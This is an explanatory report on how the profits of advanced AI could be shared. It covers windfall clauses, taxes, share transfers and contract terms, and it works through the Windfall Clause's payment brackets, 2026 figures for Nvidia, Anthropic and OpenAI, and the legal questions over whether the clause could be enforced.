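# Sharing the profits of advanced AI: windfall clauses, public funds and contract terms

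## How AI profits could become concentrated, and where they can be shared

A few companies may earn very large profits from artificial intelligence. Lawyers, economists, legislators and some of the companies themselves have proposed ways to share that money more widely. Some proposals apply after a firm has earned its profit: the firm donates part of it, the state taxes it, or the public owns some of the shares. Others apply earlier, through the contracts under which AI firms license data, sell access to their models and employ people, so that less of the income reaches the firms' owners. Both kinds rely on a forecast of where the profits will end up, and economists are far from agreeing on one.

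### Why the profits might gather in few hands

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any extreme profits. It also gives reasons to expect AI profits to become concentrated, starting with the effect of automation on wages. A company's income goes partly to its staff and partly to its owners, and economists call the owners' part the capital share. If software takes over employees' work, the wage bill shrinks and the capital share grows. Since a small part of the population owns most of the capital, inequality then grows too, other things being equal.

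How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution between automated and human labour, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other when their relative cost changes. If it is below 1, firms still need people alongside the machines, and wages rise as automation spreads. If it is above 1, firms can replace people with machines, and the share of income paid as wages falls. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which case will hold and argue only that the bad one is likely enough to prepare for.

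Economies of scale could also concentrate profits. A developer must pay for training before it has any customers, but serving each additional customer costs comparatively little. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $10 a year to run for each user. To break even in a year, the firm needs $1,010 from each user if it has one million users, but only $20 if it has 100 million. A newcomer with few customers cannot match that price, so the industry tends towards one firm or a handful.

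O'Keefe and colleagues borrowed this argument from digital industries generally, but it fits AI less well than it fits a search engine or a social network, because every answer from a model uses computing power. 高 reported in *AI利润格局*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the bank Barclays estimated in August 2026 that AI developers kept 50% to 65% or more of what customers paid for running the models, up from a share in the teens in 2025. Even at those margins, running the models costs up to 50 cents per dollar of revenue, and the total cost grows with use.

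The generality of AI could also concentrate profits. A machine-learning system may apply what it has learned in one field to another, so a firm with data from several fields can get more out of each. This favours large companies able to work in many markets at once, an advantage economists call economies of scope. But O'Keefe and colleagues note that if abilities prove hard to transfer, AI might instead produce many separate monopolies, one in each industry. And if systems come to need less data, owning a lot of it will matter less.

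### What competition could do instead

High fixed costs can also hurt the firms that bear them. A developer that has already paid for training, and has committed to pay for computing whether or not it uses it, gains from any sale priced above the cost of running the model, so it has reason to undercut its rivals. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is in roughly this position. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of computing contracts in the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, with 70% of that amount non-cancellable. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

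Prices did fall in 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors price reductions and contractual discounts had taken about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Greater use more than made up for this, and revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that "aggressive price cuts" also helped OpenAI regain momentum.

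Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices. Anyone may download and run them, so hosting companies can compete to offer the same model, and its price drifts towards the cost of the computing. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months and judges that open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek are narrowing the gap. It adds that this may not be enough to make customers switch, because a business that has built one developer's model into its own systems faces switching costs that do not fade along with the benchmark lead. Leaving can therefore be expensive even for a customer whose contract allows it.

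Barclays' analyst Ross Sandler expects developers' margins to fall as competition increases and more computing becomes available. Even if he is right, the gains may not reach the general public. Much of the developers' revenue comes from businesses, whose owners may keep what they save. The gains may instead go to suppliers. If several developers compete hard for customers and all need the same scarce chips, the chip seller can collect the profit that the developers lose to competition. The company accounts for late 2026 broadly fit this pattern.

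### Where the money is now

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of the goods sold, was 74.8%.

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the three months to September 30 and made an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quoted the company as attributing the loss to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than computing under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. Nolan, who left out pay in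 shares and the donation charges, put Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 15%. The operating loss was small relative to revenue, and in the previous quarter the company had made an operating profit of $974 million.

OpenAI is much further from profit. It lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the same three months, up from $10.1 billion in the quarter before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Its revenue was $10 billion, so it lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, not counting a further $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to a Chinese financial news report (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). The two developers' revenues are not strictly comparable because Anthropic includes its cloud partners' sales, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*).

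Nvidia's profit for one quarter was more than twice the combined revenue of both developers, whichever accounting convention is used. For now, the firm earning the largest profit from AI models is not one of the firms best known for making them. Google, however, both develops its own Gemini models and sells computing to its rival Anthropic, which has committed to spending about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud.

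No company has yet earned windfall profits as the 2020 proposal defines them. The proposal's indicative threshold is 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, which puts the threshold above $1 trillion. Nvidia would earn about $310 billion in operating income over a year if every quarter matched its latest.

### One dollar, from customer to shareholder

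A business that pays a model developer is most likely paying for tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that developers use to measure usage. Tokens brought in most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and subscriptions a smaller part, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). API access means that the customer's own software calls the model over the internet, under the developer's terms.

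A large part of each dollar an AI developer earns goes to a cloud provider, which runs the data centres. Barclays calculated this share for two hypothetical developers. The first earns about 70% of its revenue from API access. It pays the cloud provider 35 cents of each dollar to run its models, and the provider keeps about 12 of those cents as operating profit. The second earns 80% of its revenue from subscriptions and owes a strategic partner a share of its sales. It pays 41 cents, of which the provider keeps 19 as operating profit. Across the industry, training takes roughly another 48 cents. On these figures, a developer spends between 83 and 89 cents of each dollar before paying anyone for data or labour.

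Companies' actual accounts vary widely around that model. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue, by Tully's figures. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft, according to figures that Ed Zitron reported, the Financial Times verified and capefearadvisors relayed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than a dollar for each dollar of its revenue.

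The cloud provider in turn buys chips. Chips and other equipment account for around 80% of the cost of a data centre, Tully wrote, and the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). About 56 cents of every dollar Nvidia receives becomes net income. These fractions can't be multiplied together to find Nvidia's share of the customer's dollar, because Nvidia's sales are several times the two developers' revenue. Much of what Nvidia earns must therefore come from its customers' spending on AI business they expect to have later, or on uses of their own. If the expected business does not arrive, that profit could shrink without any policy.

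Another estimate places the profit closer to the customer. In *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) assigned 40% of the chain's gross profit to companies that build applications on top of models, 28% to specialist AI clouds and 24% to firms that run models for others. The estimate assumes a 40% margin for applications. It also doesn't subtract depreciation on chips, which is how clouds account for their payments to Nvidia, so it is a poor guide to who finally keeps the money.

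Data owners are outside this chain. The developer used their text, pictures or code to build the model, but whether they receive any of the dollar depends largely on whether the developer had to buy a licence. The developer's own staff do better. At OpenAI, pay in shares alone came to 26 cents per dollar of revenue. The customer's staff may lose out, because the customer may have spent the dollar on AI in order to spend less on them.

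Nvidia's shareholders received $28.1 billion in one quarter through dividends and share repurchases. The model developers' shareholders have not received a similar stream of profit, but their shares have become very valuable. OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its non-voting shares, which carry the same claim on profits as its ordinary shares.

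The gap between profit and share value affects how well each instrument would work. A tax or donation based on annual profit would raise nothing from OpenAI today, even though its owners' shares have gained value. A transfer of shares would capture some of that value immediately.

| Instrument | Where it acts | Who gains | When value moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access price | The sale from developer to customer | Customers, through a lower price or better terms | At each sale |
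| Licence fee | The developer's use of data | Data owners | When the developer licenses or uses the data |
| Wage agreement | Employment, at the developer or at its customers | Workers | With each pay packet, or when the employer brings in AI |
| Profit tax | Any firm in the chain that makes a profit | The state that levies it | After the profit |
| Donation | The profit of a firm that has promised to give | A charity or fund | After the profit |
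| Share transfer | Ownership of the firm | A public fund, a foundation or individuals | Shares at once; cash with a dividend or a sale |

### Before the market or after it

Taxes and donations are forms of redistribution, which moves income after the market has allocated it. Licence fees, access prices and wage agreements are forms of predistribution, which changes who earns what in the market through ownership, bargaining power or the rules of exchange. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning make a similar distinction in *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They describe predistribution as preventing the unequal outcomes that redistribution corrects afterwards. Their examples of predistribution include more bargaining power for the people whose labour goes into AI and an international pool of computing resources. They prefer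 to start with predistribution but regard the two approaches as complementary.

Shares are hard to classify. A public fund that buys shares in an AI company early has changed who owns the source of the income, which is predistribution by the definition above. But citizens see no money until the company pays a dividend or the fund sells, and by then the arrangement looks much like a tax on profits already earned. The label matters little in such cases, and it is more useful to ask the same four questions about every arrangement.

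A firm that has to make a payment can pass the cost on to others. For example, a developer that owes licence fees may raise its prices. The part of the cost that buyers then bear is called pass-through.

Who receives the money depends on how it is collected. Revenue from a national tax goes to that country's treasury, though the people who lose work to AI may live in other countries. A licence fee goes to whoever holds the rights, which may be a large publisher rather than the person who wrote the text.

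Workers and firms may disagree about when profits should be shared. A worker who loses a job this year has little use for a payment that depends on profits ten years away. A firm may readily agree to give away profits it does not expect to make, but resist a smaller charge due now.

If the payer refuses, a tax authority can seize assets, a data owner can sue or withhold the next batch of data, and employees can strike. Someone relying on a voluntary pledge may only be able to complain.

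## The Windfall Clause of 2020 and its payment formula

### From Bostrom's book to a draft contract

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a windfall clause in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far outperform people at intellectual work. Bostrom wanted AI developers to accept that such machines should exist only for the benefit of all humanity, and offered the clause as one way for a company to commit to this. The company would distribute its profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that would go to humanity in equal shares. Bostrom thought the promise would cost almost nothing to make, since hardly any company could expect to earn that much.

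Colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea of a windfall clause but did not pursue it for years, because they were unsure whether company law would let directors promise to give away shareholders' money. In the summer of 2018 the institute asked an intern, Cullen O'Keefe, to find out. O'Keefe described this history in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), and said that the legal question had turned out to be fairly easy and designing the clause much harder. O'Keefe then wrote the 2020 report with Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe. By then O'Keefe worked for OpenAI, which had also helped fund the project, as O'Keefe and colleagues disclose.

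The Windfall Clause measures profit relative to gross world product, while Bostrom's version measures it in dollars. It also takes a rising share of profit, whereas Bostrom's takes all profit above a ceiling, which would leave a company at that ceiling with no financial reason to earn more.

### The parties and their reasons

The contract is between a signatory, the firm that promises part of its profits, and a distributor, the body that receives the money and spends it for the public good. As a party to the contract, the distributor could sue a firm that did not pay, though whether it would win depends on contract and company law. In principle a university or even a nation could sign, but O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on companies because they lead AI development.

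O'Keefe and colleagues base their case for a clause on possible job losses as well as the concentration of profits. If AI systems could do nearly every job better or more cheaply than a person, many people might become unemployable through no fault of their own. Retraining would not help if new skills became obsolete before people finished learning them. Poorer countries could lose the route to development that cheap labour has offered. O'Keefe and colleagues do not predict these outcomes, but they argue that a real chance of them is enough to justify a clause, because a firm pays large sums only if the profits arrive. In a shorter version of the report, they suggest that the money could pay for retraining, or for useful activities that no market rewards, such as community service.

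They also hope that a clause would make the arrival of advanced AI less disruptive. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) lists reducing turbulence among the aims that become especially important if superintelligence is coming. The windfall report, which two of those three also worked on, applies this aim to profits. It argues that people who know they will share in the gains have less reason to support drastic measures, and that it is easier to agree on the shares before anyone has become rich from AI. A binding promise would also help outsiders tell a firm with serious intentions from one that has only published a list of ethical principles.

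The suggested benefits for the firm are goodwill among customers, an advantage in hiring researchers who care about the effects of their work, and a lower risk that governments will tax it heavily or seize its assets. In the interview, O'Keefe added a simpler factor, whether the company's managers like the idea. The benefits could begin at signing, long before any large payment falls due, but they may not persuade firms that are racing one another.

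### Six requirements for the formula

The windfall function is the formula that turns a firm's profit into the amount it owes. O'Keefe and colleagues set six requirements for it, including these three. Outsiders should be able to check easily whether a firm has paid what it owes (transparency). The amount should depend on the size of the world economy at the time (scale-sensitivity), because a profit that looks enormous today may look modest after decades of fast growth. The amount should also be large enough to make a difference to the problems that justify the clause (adequacy).

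A firm should also owe something small before it reaches windfall profits (pre-windfall commitment). Small payments let the distributor practise while little is at stake, and they make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to bind itself. A firm that earns more should always keep more (incentive alignment), so the total owed must not jump at any level of profit. Otherwise, a firm just below the jump would gain by wasting money to stay there. Finally, signing should not put a firm at a serious disadvantage against rivals that have not signed (competitiveness).

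The rates must be high enough to raise adequate funds but low enough to keep the firms that sign competitive. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore keep the rates low until a firm is so big that it is very unlikely to be short of money to invest.

### The brackets and what they charge

O'Keefe and colleagues offer an illustrative formula, though O'Keefe said in the interview that it would be very surprising if it were the right one. The formula works like income tax brackets. Profit means the firm's pre-tax income for the year, including its subsidiaries' income, and a designated body such as the World Bank supplies the figure for gross world product (GWP).

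| Profit as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | Amount owed at the top of the bracket, as a share of GWP | Amount owed at the top of the bracket, as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.809% | 46.8% |

Each marginal rate applies only to the profit inside its own bracket. If *p* is the firm's profit as a percentage of GWP, and *p* is between 1 and 10, the amount owed as a percentage of GWP is

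0.01 × 0.9 + 0.20 × (*p* − 1).

A firm with a profit of 2% of GWP therefore owes 0.009% + 0.20% = 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profit.

The report also gives an example in dollars, in which a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, forecasts a GWP of $268 trillion for that year (both figures are in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, again just under a tenth of the profit. For comparison, Americans gave about $428 billion to charity in 2018.

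If the profit is 10% of GWP, the firm owes 0.009 + 0.20 × 9 = 1.809% of GWP. Dividing by 10% gives the share of profit, about 18%. Huang and Manning missed this step in their essay for the Collective Intelligence Project. They wrote that such a company would donate about 1.81% of its profits, and described its staff as allocating less than 2% of the profits among billions of people. With GWP at $120 trillion, the company would earn $12 trillion and owe about $2.2 trillion, not the $217 billion their figure implies. They still have a point about inequality, since the company would keep $9.8 trillion a year.

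The total owed rises smoothly, but the rate on the last dollar still affects investment. A former equity analyst who writes as Larks, commenting on *FHI Report*, a forum post announcing the proposal, considered a project that returns 20% before tax. After a 25% corporate tax and a 50% payment under the clause, it would return only 5%, which is probably too little to attract investors. But the 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of GWP. In the 20% bracket, the same project would return 11%. O'Keefe conceded in reply that the clause would discourage some innovation, but thought its benefits probably outweighed the loss.

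O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated the expected cost of the promise to a firm in 2019. They assumed a 1% chance that the firm would reach the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They discounted future payments at 10% a year, since money due later is worth less now. The expected cost came to $649 million in 2010 dollars, roughly 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. But their calculation takes a tenth off the value for each year of delay, whereas the usual method divides by 1.1, and the difference grows large over 41 years. The usual method gives an expected cost of about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's donation. The assumed 1% chance affects the result even more, since a firm with a 10% chance of success would face an expected cost ten times as high.

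### From Apple in 2018 to Nvidia in 2026

In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned enough to owe anything under these brackets. It made about $111 billion, or 0.129% of that year's GWP of $85.8 trillion, and would have owed 1% of the $25 billion above the threshold, about $250 million. Apple came next with $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues put Apple's profit at about 0.06% of GWP, although it is closer to 0.07%. Both profits are after tax. The clause counts profit before tax, which would have raised Aramco's payment but still left Apple below the threshold.

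Nvidia is now above it. With GWP at about $120 trillion, roughly in line with recent estimates by the International Monetary Fund, payments start at a profit of $120 billion a year. Nvidia's operating income, which is close to its profit before tax, is running at about $310 billion a year, or 0.26% of GWP. The formula charges 1% of the part above the threshold:

0.01 × ($310 billion − $120 billion) = $1.9 billion.

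That is 0.6% of the profit. Nvidia paid its shareholders almost fifteen times as much in a single quarter.

Nvidia has not yet earned $310 billion in a year. Its revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. If its operating income in each of the three earlier quarters was half the latest figure, operating income for the four quarters totaled about $194 billion, and the bill falls to about $0.7 billion. Using any estimate of GWP between $110 trillion and $130 trillion changes the $1.9 billion bill by no more than about $0.1 billion.

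All of this assumes that Nvidia had signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues were thinking mainly of AI developers, and a clause signed only by OpenAI and Anthropic would have raised no money in 2026.

### Other ways to set the amount

A firm can partly choose how much profit it reports by spending more or moving money around. O'Keefe therefore told the Future of Life Institute that a formula based on market value, the total worth of a company's shares, might ultimately be better. Few managers want to push down their own share price. But a company can be worth a great deal while making no profit, so it might owe money it does not have. OpenAI's valuation, for example, is already slightly above 1% of GWP, so a threshold for market value would have to be much higher than the one for profit.

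A firm could also pay in shares. Once its profit or market value passed a set level, it would issue new shares to a charity, reducing every existing shareholder's stake in the company. It could arrange this in advance with a contingent convertible bond, a debt that turns into shares only if a stated event occurs, in this case windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that paying in shares would help a signatory raise money, because it could sell new investors shares with a stronger claim on the windfall than the charity's.

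Larks was unconvinced, because a company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling $1 billion of new shares, and one that owes shares can spend $1 billion buying back others, so the two kinds of payment are nearly equivalent. The size of the payment deters investors. The clause could protect new investors by exempting all shares issued after signing, but a start-up issues new shares repeatedly as it grows. Larks estimated that by the time the company was large, the clause might cover only about 1% of its shares. O'Keefe answered that later advice favoured giving the charity its shares at signing, while they were worth little, and ranking them behind everyone else's. This would stop the firm from putting off the charity's claim, but the investors would still bear the cost.

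A firm could also cap what each shareholder can receive and give away the rest. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. A cap directly limits the gains of the few people who would become extremely rich, but shareholders who reach it can receive no further dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider asking less of firms that are more likely to succeed, because the same promise costs those firms more.

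### Who would spend the money

O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to spend the money effectively, account for its decisions, be acceptable to the people it serves and keep the support of the firms that pay. They sketch three possible bodies but do not choose among them.

A panel of experts in fields such as public health and economics would run the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund and give grants to the projects that do the most good for the money. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve one that mainly benefited their own country. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue the managers of a charity for misusing its funds, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The fund could therefore give an outside party a contractual right to sue. One weakness is that nobody would elect the experts. The most effective projects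 also tend to be in the poorest countries, so people elsewhere might receive nothing and object. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest guaranteeing every country some money, which would make the fund more acceptable but less effective.

The Windfall Trust would treat everyone alive, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary with the legal right to hold the trustees to account. O'Keefe thought a single trust for eight billion people would be hard to run and suggested one for every 100,000 people, which would mean 80,000 trusts. Each person's share could be small, about $49 a year if 10 billion people divided the $488.12 billion from the 2060 example. That would help someone very poor but would not replace a lost wage. The charity evaluator GiveWell also rates some health programmes, including malaria prevention, as better value than cash grants. The trust might use its money to buy the firm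 or its assets, which would return part of the donation to the firm's investors. O'Keefe and colleagues count this as an attraction for firms, though the beneficiaries might not welcome it.

The AI for Good Fund would apply AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' list of aims such as ending hunger. Separate teams would work on areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure, and an oversight body would fund them and close the ones that did poorly. Its board might include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives. Widely accepted goals would give the fund some legitimacy from the start. But AI firms would help to direct the money, and the teams might need to buy AI services from the same firm that was funding them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the public to dislike that. They would let the firm supply the services free and subtract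 their value from what it owes, but only if a team had asked for them.

Legitimacy matters more for a distributor of sums this large than for an ordinary charity. O'Keefe said in the interview that such a distributor would begin to look less like traditional philanthropy and more like a kind of government. The report suggests electing some of the decision-makers or letting individuals challenge decisions in court. However, it also suggests giving firms some influence over the spending, because they have to agree to the clause. A firm that dislikes the proposed distributor can refuse to sign, but the intended beneficiaries have no comparable veto. A tax would at least leave the spending to elected governments.

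### Whether it would ever pay, and who would stay in control

O'Keefe and colleagues are not very confident that firms should adopt the clause, and they devote a long part of the report to objections. One is that no firm will ever earn enough for the clause to matter. They reply that they designed it for an unlikely situation, that other policies must deal with the likelier ones, and that later versions could use better thresholds. They also think the promise could reassure people even if it never led to a large payment. Their case looks stronger now than in 2020. Apple would have needed about fourteen times its 2018 profit to reach 1% of GWP, whereas Nvidia would need about four times its current annual rate of profit.

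Another reason for doubt, according to CIP's essay, is that governments would step in first. Huang and Manning point to the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose revenue peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4% of world output before the US government broke it up. O'Keefe and colleagues are less sure that competition law would stop an AI monopoly, because American law does not forbid a monopoly gained without anticompetitive conduct. This answers only part of the objection, since a government can also nationalise a company, as Britain did with the East India Company.

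The clause could also pay little if several firms share the profits. Suppose ten firms each earn 0.9% of GWP. Each owes 1% of the part above 0.1%, so together they owe 0.08% of GWP. One firm earning the same total, 9% of GWP, would owe 1.609%, about twenty times as much. People who had lost their jobs to AI would need just as much help in either case. The formula depends on the size of the largest firms, which is a poor measure of how much AI has harmed workers.

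The other objection is that the clause shares out money but leaves control of the technology in private hands. A firm earning 10% of GWP would give away 18% of its profit and still decide what its systems do and who may use them. Payment in shares would not change this, because O'Keefe and colleagues would use non-voting shares to avoid legal difficulties. They largely accept the objection. They sympathise with the view that everyone should have a say in so powerful a technology, but regard control as a more complex question and chose to write about who should benefit. They insist only that decisions about how to spend the money be legitimate and accountable. Huang and Manning doubt that money and control can be separated, since a company with that much power might get its promise overturned or ignore it.

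## Whether a court would enforce a windfall clause

A court might refuse to uphold a windfall clause because the directors had no right to sign it, or it might uphold the clause but award the distributor too little when the firm refuses to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues studied the directors' powers most closely and concluded that American law lets directors sign. Later critics have worried more about what happens if the firm breaks its promise.

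### The directors' right to sign

A promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars raises the question of whether directors are breaching their duty to the people whose money they manage. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American corporations, companies may give to charity if the directors believe the gift serves the company. The benefit can be uncertain or hard to measure, such as goodwill. Under the business judgment rule, a court defers to the directors' belief as long as they acted in good faith, informed themselves properly and had no personal stake in the decision. Without this protection, directors would avoid worthwhile risks because a judge might later blame them for failures caused by bad luck.

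The gift must also be "reasonable". Delaware courts use the federal tax code as a guide, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. The only Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on this point, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, concerned a gift to a museum. One side valued it at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The judge approved a settlement that included the gift without deciding which figure was right, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the approval.

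A payment under the clause might exceed 10% of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. Under their formula, the payment exceeds 10% of profit only when profit is more than 1.9% of gross world product, and 17% only when profit is more than about 6.4%. In their 2060 example, the firm pays 9.8%. A shareholder might therefore struggle to call the payment unreasonable even in hindsight. But one case about a museum is weak support for what could be the largest corporate gift in history.

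Other legal systems seem no stricter. Bridge's *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a series of forum posts on the clause, explains that English courts overrule directors only for bad faith or for a decision that no reasonable director could have made. Chinese company law requires companies to "bear social responsibilities", but nobody can enforce that provision.

### How the cost grows as the windfall nears

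The $649 million that O'Keefe and colleagues estimated as the expected cost of signing in 2019 comes from adding up yearly payments that start 41 years later and lose a tenth of their value for each year of delay:

$488.12 billion × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + …) = $488.12 billion × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 = $64.9 billion.

Multiplying by the assumed 1% chance gives $649 million, and a large company's board could plausibly decide that goodwill and easier hiring were worth that much.

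Now suppose that the windfall is only ten years away:

$488.12 billion × 0.9¹⁰ ÷ 0.1 = $1.7 trillion.

At a 1% chance, the expected cost is $17 billion, as much as Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The usual method of discounting gives nearly $21 billion. A firm that close to a windfall would probably rate its chances above 1%, and at 10% the cost reaches $170 billion. The world economy would be smaller in ten years than in 2060, so a windfall equal to the same share of it would cost less, but this offsets only part of a 26-fold increase.

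The legal argument is therefore strongest for a firm that will probably never pay much, and it weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. Payments in the lowest bracket are easier to defend. Nvidia would owe money immediately, but at 0.6% of profit the payment would be an ordinary corporate gift.

Signing early also makes the clause harder to challenge later. Shareholders normally have three years to sue over a breach of duty, starting when the directors make the contract. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986. The court rejected their argument that each payment was a new wrong, because a payment required by a valid contract is a legal obligation.

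A shareholder who sued in time and proved a breach of duty might still fail to stop the payments. Before blocking a contract, a Delaware judge weighs the harm to innocent parties. When shareholders of the energy company El Paso challenged its merger with Kinder Morgan, the judge thought they would probably win the argument about the directors' conduct, but refused to rewrite the merger contract because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the new terms. O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts to give the same protection to a charity with a contractual right to the money.

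### The comparison with stock options

O'Keefe and colleagues also compare the clause to stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2005 Facebook granted options to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. The options eventually brought Zuckerberg more than $5.3 billion before tax. They were worth far less when Facebook granted them, and $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay at a company that small.

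The comparison with stock options is weak because options give managers a reason to raise the share price, so shareholders get something in return. As Bridge notes, a promise to a charity has no such effect, and directors may need a better justification for the promise.

Tesla's 2018 award to its chief executive, Elon Musk, shows that even options can fail in court. The award let Musk buy 1% of Tesla's shares for each of 12 sets of targets the company met, and it had met them all by early 2023 (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package*). Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, cancelled the award in 2024 because the directors had breached their duties. The package was then worth about $56 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package*.

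The state's Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025, but only because cancelling it would have left Musk unpaid for work he had already done. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation* explains that the court did not decide whether the directors had breached their duties. The case depended partly on Musk's influence over the deal, which a charity would not normally have. But a charity that had done nothing in return for the promise could not argue, as Musk could, that cancelling it would leave past work unpaid.

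### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which name a public benefit in their charters alongside profit. Under Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects and the stated public benefit. They could defend a windfall clause as part of the company's purpose, without having to show that the goodwill it earned would cover its cost.

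Directors of a public benefit corporation also have more freedom when selling the company. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best price for shareholders. The Court of Chancery has held that public benefit corporations are exempt from this rule, according to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026). Their directors could therefore turn down the highest bidder in favour of one willing to honour the clause.

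But nobody outside the company could force them to. Directors owe no duty to people merely because those people would gain from the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires them to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% would cost $25 billion. A shareholder who met the threshold might also sue the board for giving away too much. Public benefit status makes a clause easier to sign, but it does not replace a contract with a distributor that can sue for the money.

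### Turning a pledge into a contract

American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The consideration need not be worth as much as the promise. The distributor could pay $1, publicise the firm's generosity or agree to set up charitable programmes.

A distributor that gave nothing in return for the firm's promise could invoke promissory estoppel. This doctrine makes a promise binding if the firm should have expected others to act on it, they did, and only enforcement can prevent injustice. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, treats a pledge to a charity as binding without proof that anyone acted on it. California and New York require that proof, but O'Keefe and colleagues think a distributor could point to the work of setting itself up, or to other firms that had signed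 because of the pledge.

The Restatement also lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires", so a judge might award far less than the clause's formula would produce. A promise made as part of a genuine exchange would therefore be safer than a promise to make a gift.

In England promissory estoppel is only a defence to a claim, so it cannot be the basis for one. A firm could instead sign a deed, a formal document that is binding even if the other side gives nothing in return. Consideration, meaning something given in return for a promise, is also easy to supply. Bridge cites an English case in which three used chocolate wrappers were enough.

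### What the distributor could recover

In *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, Bridge, then a law student, planned to test the clause against the law of seven jurisdictions. Bridge wrote at length about England and Wales before shelving the project in 2023, and found that the main problem was the remedy.

An English court normally awards damages, enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Damages should work if the firm has earned windfall profits but withholds the payment, because the formula gives the amount and both parties had such a payment in mind when they signed.

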